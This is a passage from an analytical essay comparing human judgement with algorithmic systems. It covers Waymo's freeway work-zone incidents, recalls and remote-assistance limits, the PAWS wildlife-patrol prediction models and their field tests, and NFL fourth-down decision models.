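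### Fewer than a fifth of the injury crashes

If 841 crashes are 82% of the total expected from human drivers, that total is about 1,026, and Waymo's cars had about 185. The same arithmetic works for the more severe crashes that Waymo lists:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,026 | About 185 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
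| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

The human column is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start from police crash records and the number of miles people drive in the same areas. Because Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government, they add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

They also adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. If driverless cars do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair human rate to compare them with is 4.8, and using 2.8 would make the cars look worse than they are. Waymo calls this a dynamic benchmark, and Waymo (2025) describes the data files that let outsiders redo the calculation.

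Waymo's safety record has had some outside scrutiny. A journal accepted an earlier paper by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own study and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, pointing out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

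A better objection is that the average driver is not an expert, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or newly licensed. But experience alone seems unlikely to make a human driver as safe as Waymo. An experienced driver would need less than a fifth of the average injury crash rate to match it. Waymo's count also includes crashes that other people cause, such as hitting the car from behind, so even a perfect driver would have some.

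A car could still handle freeway closures badly without much effect on its average crash rate, because closures are a small part of anyone's driving. Waymo only started carrying passengers on freeways in Los Angeles in November 2025.

### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned freeway roadworks six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered an active work zone. Waymo reported these incidents and the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A passenger quoted by SFist (2026) described a car going through cones and past construction trucks at highway speed, with police behind it.

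Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 of them. Because Waymo owns the cars and the defect was in their software, the recall consisted of a software update. The update was meant to make the cars recognise freeway roadworks more reliably, give roadworks more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

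The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the next recall documents, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder as it tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

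On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones, posing "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

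Waymo replied that the closures on US 101 had involved no collisions or injuries, and it later said the same of all the closed-lane events in the November recall. That matters, but it doesn't prove the driving was safe. Like the air traffic examiners, the DMV considered what could have happened, in this case to the people working at the closures.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day, and this one followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November, but it had no remedy yet for closed freeway lanes other than keeping its cars off freeways.

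### What a driver makes of a row of cones

Most people would handle these scenes without much thought. The cues are ordinary:

| Scene | What a driver can see | What a driver infers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | Closure signs at the ramp | The freeway is closed, even if the ramp looks clear |
| Bay Area, May | Cones with gaps wide enough for a car | The row is a barrier, and there may be people on foot behind it |
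| Interstate 280, November | Patrol cars slowing everyone down, and other drivers staying behind them | Nobody may pass, and the road ahead is empty for a reason |
| Intersection with an officer | An officer gives a signal and then disappears from view | The last instruction still applies |

The software failed to interpret the signs and cones or gave them too little weight. The car's cameras presumably recorded the cones, so a lack of raw information is an unlikely explanation. A lack of situated cognition is also unlikely, because a driver could tell from a photograph that the lane is closed, without much understanding of other people.

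Waymo's filing mentions both possibilities. An invented example shows how either could lead to the same mistake. Suppose there is a hazard in the open lane. Staying behind it costs 20 points. Driving between the cones costs 5, plus 200 if there is something dangerous on the other side, which has probability p:

V(stay) = −20

V(cross) = −5 − 200p

Crossing looks better whenever p is below 0.075. A car that doesn't recognise the work zone might put p at 0.01 and cross. A car that recognises it and correctly puts p at 0.3 will stay, unless its designers set the cost of danger behind the cones at 40 instead of 200, in which case it will cross anyway. (Waymo has not published how its software weighs these things. The software relies heavily on machine learning, but outsiders can't tell whether a learned policy or some other part made the mistake.)

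The police roadblock comes closest to what Suchman described. In a traffic break, a patrol car slows all the lanes behind it so that crews can deal with something further on. The officers signal with their cars, and other drivers show that they have understood by hanging back. When one car tried to pass, the officer made the signal clearer by moving into its path, which an ordinary driver who had misunderstood the flashing lights would probably understand. The officer repaired the misunderstanding, as the human partners had in the cooking games.

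The case of the officer at the intersection is a simpler problem of memory. The car had recognized the officer's signal, but it needed to keep following the signal after the officer was out of view.

### Who answers when the car asks

Waymo's cars can ask people for help. In a 2024 blog post about what it calls fleet response, the company described roughly this procedure:

1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as cones that might or might not close a road, and sends a question to a helper.
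2. The helper looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can replay the last few moments.
3. The helper answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.
4. The software takes the advice into account and decides what to do.

The software defers questions to the helper but keeps control of the car, so the helper never steers or brakes. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made the same distinction at a US Senate hearing in February 2026. Later that month, the company told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one helper for every 43 cars, which is possible only because most cars don't need help most of the time.

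Remote assistance resembles the experiment suggested earlier, in which an experienced driver makes decisions from an office using the same video. If helpers reliably recognise closures that the software misses, they must be interpreting the same video better, since they can't edge forward or make eye contact with a worker. But Waymo doesn't appear to have published how often its helpers are right or how they compare with a driver in the car.

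Remote helpers are also no use when the software doesn't detect that it needs one, as when a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The June recall partly addressed this by allowing more remote assistance in freeway construction zones, but only after a car had entered one.

California has also set new standards for remote operations staff and now lets officials order driverless cars out of an emergency area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. This limit doesn't apply to requests for help sent by the cars themselves.

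### Three hundred questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as people do. In a blog post three days later, the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm before crossing, and the blackout created a backlog of these requests. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

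Seventy remote helpers can be more than enough for 3,000 cars on an ordinary day but far too few during a blackout. The arithmetic is easier with a smaller, hypothetical fleet.

Suppose 600 cars each send one question an hour, at random times, and a helper takes 30 seconds on average to answer. That makes 10 questions a minute, enough to keep 5 helpers busy. Ten helpers can answer 20 a minute. Erlang C, the standard formula for queues of this kind, gives a 3.6% chance that a car has to wait, and the cars that do wait are delayed by an average of 6 seconds. More than 20 questions arrive in about one minute out of 630. From these figures, a manager might reasonably conclude that 10 helpers are too many.

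If a power cut turns off the traffic signals in half the city, 300 cars could reach a dark signal within the same minute and all send requests for help. With remote helpers giving 20 answers a minute, the last car would wait 15 minutes. Answering every car within one minute would take 150 helpers.

It gets worse if the cars ask again at the next dark signal. Say a moving car reaches one every 3 minutes. With all 300 moving, there would be 100 questions a minute, five times what the helpers can handle. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting doesn't ask anything new. It grows until the helpers' 20 answers a minute limit how many cars can move. Each answer buys a car 3 minutes of driving, so:

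cars moving = 20 × 3 = 60

cars standing still = 300 − 60 = 240

average wait at each signal = 240 / 20 = 12 minutes

This assumes that the other half of the fleet needs no help at all.

The calculation for the ordinary day went wrong because it assumed that cars ask for help independently. One car's uncertainty about some cones is unrelated to that of another car across town, so busy and quiet moments largely cancel out. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help at once. Doubling both the fleet and the number of helpers would make waits even rarer on an ordinary day, but a blackout that affected twice as many cars would still leave four out of five of them stranded.

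Having the cars ask for help less often works much better than hiring more helpers. If each car asked at only one dark signal in ten, the 300 cars would send 10 questions a minute, and the 10 helpers could easily keep up. They would fall behind if the cars asked at more than one in five. After the blackout, Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively, but this means the cars will sometimes go ahead when a person might have told them to wait.

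Human drivers have an advantage in a blackout. Each car has its own decision-maker, so 300 drivers at 300 dark signals don't have to wait for a remote helper. Their judgement isn't necessarily better than a driverless car's, and they still block one another at intersections.

### Half an hour of human driving

The events on the freeways suggest that driverless cars lack something people know about roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that for everyday traffic, a program needs to study surprisingly little human driving to learn it.

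They trained small driving policies in simulation, in two stages. First they fitted an imitator to a small sample of recorded driving. Then a new policy practised by self-play, controlling every vehicle in the scene. It received 1 point for reaching its destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and paid a penalty for departing from the imitator. The idea is the same as the price on leaving human habit in Diplomacy. The penalty runs in the opposite direction, however. With τ for the imitator and π for the policy, it is

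λ · Σ_a τ(a) · log(τ(a)/π(a))

The penalty becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to something people often do, such as waiting. In the Diplomacy version, the penalty for dropping a common human action could be smaller.

Each policy practised for about 63 years of simulated driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then placed it in 10,000 new nine-second scenes in which all the other road users followed their recorded paths:

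| Training | Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
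| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and adding more made little difference. The collisions also became milder. The share involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% with it. The policies trained by self-play alone also drove much too fast, threading through narrow gaps, and finished in 38 time steps on average. Those trained with human data took 64, kept a longer distance and gave way at intersections.

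In the last column, the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data reached its goal safely only about as often as the one trained with none, partly because it left the road more often. The human data changed the types of failure more than the overall failure rate.

Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some were practically unavoidable because a recorded car cut in without warning. They tested the policies with simulated cars that follow simple rules, but never with people. Because recorded cars can't react, the main test measured whether a policy fits into traffic, but not whether it can negotiate. There is also no score for human drivers to compare with the policy's score.

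It is also unclear whether a person was driving in every clip. The researchers used only the path of the car that made each recording, because that path was usually the cleanest, and that car was one of Waymo's own self-driving cars.

The result contrasts with Hanabi, where 1,858 human games were far too few for a program trained with an imitator as its partner. Some of the difference probably comes from how the data are used, since here the imitator only restrains the policy and doesn't have to be a good partner. Driving conventions also recur so often that almost any half-hour in traffic includes following other cars, giving way and staying in lane.

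A random half-hour of driving probably doesn't include a police roadblock. If a driver meets a traffic break once in 500 hours, the chance of one in that half-hour is about one in a thousand. The study therefore provides little evidence about the scenes that got Waymo banned from freeways. To cover those scenes, someone would have to find recordings, write rules, or run simulations with officers who behave realistically.

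### How often do people drive into closures?

Human drivers also enter closed lanes and ignore police officers. We would need to know how often they do so, per mile or preferably per closure encountered, to conclude from Waymo's incidents that people are better at this, but no such rate appears to be known. Waymo's own rate isn't public either, because the company hasn't said how many freeway miles its cars drove between the summer update and the November restriction.

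The missing mileage makes a large difference. There were 11 known closed-lane events from 1 October to 9 November. If the cars drove 5 million freeway miles in that period, they entered a closure about once every 450,000 miles. Someone who drives 4,500 freeway miles a year would take a century to make that mistake once. If the cars drove only 1 million miles, the equivalent would be about 20 years. Many people would guess that the average driver makes this mistake less than once every 20 years, but few could confidently say that it happens less than once a century.

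Reporting is also uneven. Waymo's cars record their trips, and the company has to report safety defects to regulators, but a person who drives through some cones and finds a way out probably doesn't tell anyone.

US school transport officials estimate from one-day counts by bus drivers that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses roughly 40 million times in a school year, or about 12 times for every million miles that Americans drive. Waymo's cars have also done this, and according to Claims Journal, federal investigators are examining whether last year's update failed to fix the problem, since most of the violations came after it. That is a bad record for a repair, but without a comparable rate for Waymo, it doesn't show that people are more careful around school buses.

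The way the mistakes cluster is better evidence that people and the software differ. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, seven cars entered the Bay Area closure on another, and the November cases include two groups of three. When one person misreads a set of cones, the next driver may well get it right. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to do the same until someone moves the cones or steps in. A fleet could therefore make mistakes less often than people do and still have several cars enter the same work zone.

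## Wildlife patrols: rangers' knowledge and sparse poaching records

Poachers hide their snares, which are wire loops that tighten around a passing animal, and try to set them where no ranger will come. A snare costs between 50 cents and 2 dollars, so losing a few does little to deter them. Rangers have to search enormous areas. At Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, 72 rangers were covering 4,300 square kilometres in 2018, or about 60 square kilometres each.

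Each side's best choice depends on the other's, as an invented example shows. A park has two valleys and enough rangers to patrol one of them each day. A poacher gains 6 points from a day in the north, which has more animals, or 3 from a day in the south, but loses 3 in either if rangers are there. If the rangers always patrol the north, the poacher goes south and gains 3 every day. Suppose they instead patrol the north on a random 60% of days and the south on the rest:

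V(north) = 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6

V(south) = 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6

The poacher now gains 0.6 a day in either valley, four fifths less than before, and the rangers have done no extra work.

This is the idea behind PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a research project that began in 2014. Real poachers don't calculate so exactly. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *PAWS*, therefore assume that poachers favour places with many animals and few patrols, without always choosing the best one. The probability that they set snares in area i is proportional to

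exp(w₁·c_i + w₂·R_i + w₃·P_i)

where c_i is the chance of a patrol, R_i the reward if there is none and P_i the penalty if there is one. The weights have to come from data about what poachers have done.

### What patrol records leave out

Poaching records are sparse. In December 2025, patrol teams in Kenya covered 40,566 kilometres and removed 881 snares, or one for every 46 kilometres, according to the Sheldrick Wildlife Trust's *Anti-Poaching Report* (2026). In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) divided three parks into one-kilometre squares and measured how often rangers who patrolled a square in a three-month period found signs of poaching. Rangers found signs 14.3% of the time in Murchison Falls, Uganda, but only 0.36% of the time in Srepok, which left 155 positive examples from six years.

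Rangers also walk past snares. One simple formula for the chance that they find poaching that is really there, after walking c kilometres in a square, is

1 − exp(−kc)

where k measures how well they search. If k is 0.2, they have an 18% chance after 1 kilometre and 86% after 10. Now suppose that a fifth of all squares contain snares. If rangers find nothing after 1 kilometre, the chance that the square has snares only falls from 20% to 17%. After 10 kilometres it falls to 3%. The record says "nothing found" in both cases.

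Missed snares also distort the map of poaching. If rangers walk 10 kilometres in one square and 1 kilometre in another with the same number of snares, they may record almost five times as many in the first. Squares that nobody visits produce no records. Frequent patrols may also drive poachers out of a valley, and its records then look like those of a valley where poachers never set snares. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019) warn in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* that this effect is hard to identify from patrols' own records.

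In *Detecting wildlife poaching*, researchers got around the problem by planting imitation snares in a South African reserve, so they knew how many there were to find. Detection rates were generally low. Systematic searches found the highest proportion of snares, so the reserve could have improved its usual patrols without software.

### From the records to a patrol plan

The system that Xu and colleagues built works roughly like this:

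1. For each square, the researchers list fixed features such as slope, animal density and the distance to the nearest road, river, village and patrol post. They add how far rangers walked there in the previous period.
2. They label the square 1 if rangers found signs of poaching in the current period and 0 if they did not.
3. They train 10 or 20 models. Every model gets all the 1s, but each drops the 0s from squares where rangers walked less than a certain distance, and this distance rises from one model to the next.
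4. A weighted combination of the models predicts the chance that a given amount of patrolling will find poaching in each square, and how uncertain that prediction is.
5. An optimiser picks routes that start and end at a patrol post and promise the most finds, with a deduction for uncertainty.

The third step accounts for snares that rangers miss. A square marked 1 certainly had poaching, but the reliability of a 0 depends on how thoroughly rangers searched the square. In tests on later years, the system ranked a square with recorded poaching above one without about 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the park, compared with 50% for random guessing.

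An earlier model, CAPTURE, had one layer for the chance that poachers strike and another for the chance that rangers notice. Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) found in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* that CAPTURE sometimes predicted almost certain attacks on 80% of the squares. Decision trees, which are much simpler models built from yes-or-no questions, predicted better. They think the records were too few and too noisy to support the complex model.

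The models use the previous period's patrols to account for poachers' reactions, so they can learn whether snares tend to become rarer after heavy patrolling. But the planning step gives each square its own poacher, who either sets snares there or doesn't. It therefore leaves out moving to the next square, which was the first response of the poacher in the two valleys.

The deduction for uncertainty has an awkward effect too. If g is the predicted chance of a find and ν its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, a square is worth

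g − b·g·ν

where b sets the size of the deduction. With b at 0.5, a little-known square with a 30% chance of a find and an uncertainty of 0.8 is worth 0.18. A familiar square with a 20% chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 is worth 0.19, so the patrol goes back to the familiar one.

Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. They calculated this figure, rather than counting snares, by scoring plans made with and without a deduction for uncertainty. They scored both kinds of plan with the formula that includes the deduction, which is the formula the first kind was designed to maximise.

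### Experts' scores for places without records

Rangers and managers have opinions about places that the records don't cover. Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching*, tried to turn these opinions into training data at Huang Ni He, a reserve in north-eastern China. In an average year, its rangers found poaching in about 30 squares, found nothing in about 9,300 and didn't visit about 44,500.

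No expert can score tens of thousands of squares, so the researchers had a program sort them into 40 groups with similar features. Experts then rated the threat in each group from 1 to 10. The researchers repeated this with 50 groups to allow for inconsistent answers, and gave each square the lower of its two scores.

Unvisited squares that scored 6 or more went into the training data as if rangers had found poaching there. The researchers also added a random sample of unvisited squares as if they were safe, reasoning that experts had stayed away because the threat was low. The results for the decision trees were:

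| Training data | Flagged squares that had poaching | Poaching squares that the model flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol records | 17% | 31% | 0.219 |
| Records and experts' high-risk squares | 5% | 35% | 0.087 |
| Records and "safe" unvisited squares | 19% | 27% | 0.223 |
| Records and both | 18% | 31% | 0.227 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, and a perfect score is 1. The experts' scores lowered F1 when used alone and added 0.004 when used with the "safe" squares. Gurumurthy and colleagues call the overall improvement significant, but they give no margins of error and say that results varied a great deal between test runs.

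Asking the experts for general rules worked worse. They gave ranges for 11 features, but only four fitted the records. For example, they expected more snares close to rivers, which the records did not show. The researchers used the four features to pick 1,000 more "poaching" squares, but the F1 score still fell from 0.223 to 0.189. The experts had said it was difficult to judge one feature without considering the others.

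However, the test may be unfair to the experts. It could only score predictions for squares that rangers had patrolled, so an expert who was right about an unvisited valley got no credit. The experiment shows that the experts' estimates barely help where records exist. The estimates were sought for places without records, and the experiment can't show how much they help there.

Rangers also tried a version of the model without the experts' scores. In October 2017 they chose two routes through rarely patrolled squares that the model had flagged, and found 22 snares in two days. Over the following winter, 34 patrols found 7 snares. The rangers attributed the low number mainly to China's reduced tolerance of poaching that year.

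### High-risk and low-risk areas in three parks

Kar and colleagues ran the first field test in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. For a month, rangers patrolled two areas that the model rated as risky but that they had seldom visited, because they had thought other places more important. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and one active snare. In the category that includes snares, they recorded 3 finds that month, compared with a historical average of 0.73 a month in and around those areas.

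The test is only weak evidence against the rangers' earlier judgement, because it had no control group and a month of careful searching might have found snares in any neglected area. Xu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, call the test inconclusive.

Later tests compared areas of high and low predicted risk without telling the rangers which was which. Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Taking it for a Test Drive*, had rangers patrol 27 areas of Queen Elizabeth over five months. Xu and colleagues then ran tests for five months in Murchison Falls and four in Srepok. In the table, a "find" means a snare sighting in Queen Elizabeth and a square with signs of poaching in the other two parks.

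| Test | Predicted risk | Finds | Distance patrolled | Finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, November 2016 to March 2017 | High | 15 | 130 km | 11.6 |
| | Low | 4 | 322 km | 1.2 |
| Murchison Falls, November to December 2017 | High | 6 | 72 km | 8.4 |
| | Low | 2 | 13 km | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, January to March 2018 | High | 17 | 197 km | 8.6 |
| | Low | 1 | 45 km | 2.2 |
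| Srepok, December 2018 to January 2019 | High | 14 | 104 km | 13.5 |
| | Low | 0 | 84 km | 0 |

The tenfold difference in Queen Elizabeth is based on very little evidence. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any snares, and the published average and standard deviation imply that 12 of the 15 sightings came from one of them.

In Murchison Falls, rangers found poaching in 23 of 54 high-risk squares and 3 of 23 low-risk ones. But they walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk square and 2.5 in each low-risk one, and rangers find more when they search longer. In the first trial, they found more poaching per kilometre in the low-risk squares, though two finds in 13 kilometres are too few to show much. Xu and colleagues take the extra walking as a sign that the rangers already had a sense of which areas were worth searching, but the rangers may instead have stayed longer where they had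 found something.

Srepok provides the best evidence for the model, because rangers searched high-risk and low-risk areas about equally hard. In a second trial there, in February and March 2019, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk squares and, as in the first trial, in none of the low-risk ones.

They also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. Not all of that increase can be credited to the model. Rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month, but the test areas accounted for only 19 over two months, so some of the snares probably came from elsewhere in the park.

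### The missing comparison with rangers' own choices

These tests measured whether the model can tell risky places from safe ones. None compared its choices with those that rangers would have made in the same weeks, so they don't show whether the software or the rangers plan patrols better.

Fang and colleagues counted 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre on patrols planned by the PAWS software in Malaysia, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. They concede that this is not a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The people who normally planned the patrols said that the software's top routes were close to their own. If so, its main benefit may be to save them work.

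Critchlow, Plumptre and Andira (2016), in *Improving Law Enforcement Effectiveness and Efficiency in Protected Areas*, used a different statistical method to redirect patrols in Queen Elizabeth. Detections of illegal activity rose by more than 250% in some cases with the same resources. Rangers still did the searching, so this is evidence that the method augmented their work. According to the University of York's press release, *Poaching patrol* (2016), poaching locations had changed little from year to year. If poachers keep returning to the same places, a good map of past finds may be more useful than a theory of how they respond to patrols.

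A direct test would assign patrols at random to follow either the software's plan or the rangers' own. It would need to be larger than the earlier tests. Rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park had made about 4 finds per 100 kilometres. If each group walked 1,000 kilometres and one method was 50% better, the expected result would be 60 finds to 40, a difference about twice the size of ordinary chance variation. Because snares come in clusters, the patrols would need to walk farther than this. Still, the teams in Kenya cover 2,000 kilometres, the total for both groups, in less than two days.

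No such test from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, though modelling has continued. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) plans patrols against a wider range of possible poacher behaviour. It used synthetic and recorded poaching data, not new patrols. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) tries to get more out of scarce data.

Recent deployments have done more for record-keeping. SMART, the software that supplies PAWS with its patrol data, formed an alliance with EarthRanger, a similar system, in October 2025, according to WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025). Patrols at one park in Vietnam used to describe their routes and finds in written notes and now record them with SMART, according to Mongabay's *Tech helps Vietnam rangers turn the tide on poaching* (2026). Better records should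 help future models. However, Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025) reports that poachers are also using technology to avoid patrols, so older records may become a poorer guide to what they do.

### Do rangers know more than their records?

Rangers may know little about the same areas that are missing from the data. Someone who always patrols near the road learns a lot about snares there but gets no feedback about anywhere else, so their intuition about other areas lacks one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for being trustworthy. A model that treats unvisited squares as safe will repeat the rangers' mistakes. If they have wrongly avoided a valley for years, the model will also direct patrols elsewhere, and nobody will collect the evidence needed to correct either the rangers or the model.

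Rangers also learn about a park in ways other than finding snares. The first PAWS routes crossed a lake in Uganda and very steep ground in Malaysia, and the patrollers went around them. In Srepok, conversations with rangers led the researchers to make separate predictions for the wet and dry seasons, since many rivers there are impassable when it rains. In Mongabay's *A targeted, data-driven approach* (2026), members of the Vietnamese patrol unit say they grew up around the forest they protect. Rangers may also hear from an informant that someone is about to set snares, which none of the features in these models could represent.

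Most of this is extra information, not situated cognition. Once rangers had explained the lakes, slopes and seasons, the researchers could build them into the software. Tips are harder to include because they go out of date quickly. The search itself fits Suchman's account better, because in the first Queen Elizabeth test the model picked the areas and rangers on the spot decided where to look within them.

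Managers' experience can mislead them as well. In a study of rhino reserves in and around South Africa's Kruger National Park, GKEPF (2026) used statistics to test managers' assumptions about which protective measures work. It also used the managers' experience because the data had limits, such as too few reserves with and without a given measure.

Rangers and software can't learn about places that nobody visits, so Fang and colleagues let planners reserve a share of patrols for new areas. These patrols take more effort because patrollers have to find water and get around unexpected obstacles. In Malaysia, patrollers found 1.09 signs of human activity per kilometre on the first 20 kilometres of such routes, slightly more than on PAWS patrols as a whole.

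## Football tactics: coaches and models trained on few matches

Every professional football match is recorded in detail, but it has only one result, however many plays lead up to it. Coaches want to know which choices win matches, so the small number of results limits what software can learn about whether an American football team should "go for it" on fourth down and how a soccer team should position its players at a corner kick.

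### Kick the ball or go for it

An American football team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball 10 yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball stopped. Getting the ball across the opponent's goal line is a touchdown, usually worth 7 points including the kick that follows.

On fourth down, the coach has three options. The team can go for it, using its last attempt to gain the yards it still needs. It can punt, which gives the ball to the other team but sends it far down the field. If it is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth 3 points.

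A fourth-down model is a value-driven algorithm that estimates the team's chance of winning after each option and recommends the highest. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a model on past games to estimate the chance that a team starting a new set of downs will win, given the score, the time left, its position on the field and how strong the betting market thinks it is.
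2. Estimate from past plays how often teams gain the yards they need, how often field goals succeed and how far punts travel.
3. For each option, average the winning chances after success and failure, weighted by how likely each is.

In one game from 2023, the New England Patriots were 4 points behind in the third quarter. They were 17 yards from the goal line and needed 3 yards for a new set of downs. The model gave these estimates:

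| Option | Chance of success | Winning chance after success | Winning chance after failure | Overall winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |
| Punt | | | | 32.0% |

Going for it has an advantage of 1.1 percentage points. The analyst Ben Baldwin, who posts a model's recommendations online, put the advantage at 3.6 percentage points and called it strong. Brill and colleagues estimate that a typical coach would kick the field goal 85% of the time.

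### Romer's 959 kicks

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, the economist David Romer (2005) found that coaches kicked far too often. He used the first quarters of 732 National Football League (NFL) games and measured the value of each situation in points, a reasonable substitute for the chance of winning that early in a game.

The clearest example is a fourth down 2 yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain to earn 3 points. Trying for a touchdown has about a three-sevenths chance of earning 7, which is also 3 on average. But a team that scores must then kick the ball to its opponent, which costs it about 0.6 points. A team that fails leaves its opponent stuck beside its own goal line, and Romer's estimates make that worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. If p is the chance of a touchdown:

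V(kick) = 3 − 0.6 = 2.4

V(go) = 6.4p + 1.5(1 − p)

Going for it is worth about 3.6 when p is three sevenths, and it is the better choice whenever p is above 18%. Teams faced this decision nine times in Romer's data and kicked every time.

Over the whole field, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. They rarely made the opposite mistake, going for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs on which kicking was better. Still, correcting these mistakes would win a team only about one more game every three seasons. Nearly all later researchers have agreed that coaches were too cautious, according to *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023).

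The main objection comes from game theory. Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer estimated their chances of success from third-down plays. But the defence may play differently on fourth down, when it can worry less about a long gain and concentrate on protecting the few yards the offence needs. Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of "Going For It" (When No One Does)*, built a model in which both teams adjust to this difference. Its success rates were so much lower than Romer's that teams in their own half should generally kick, which is close to what they did.

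Adams also tried two other methods, one using real fourth-down attempts and the other using plays simulated in the video game *Madden NFL 07*. The results of both broadly agreed with Romer, as do later records. *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think* (Brill and Wyner, 2024) reports that teams needing 5 yards succeeded 42.7% of the time on fourth down and 43.4% on third. Teams choose when to go for it, so those attempts may be unusual. But Brill and colleagues note that the success rate has not fallen as attempts have become more common, which would be hard to explain if defences had a large untapped advantage.

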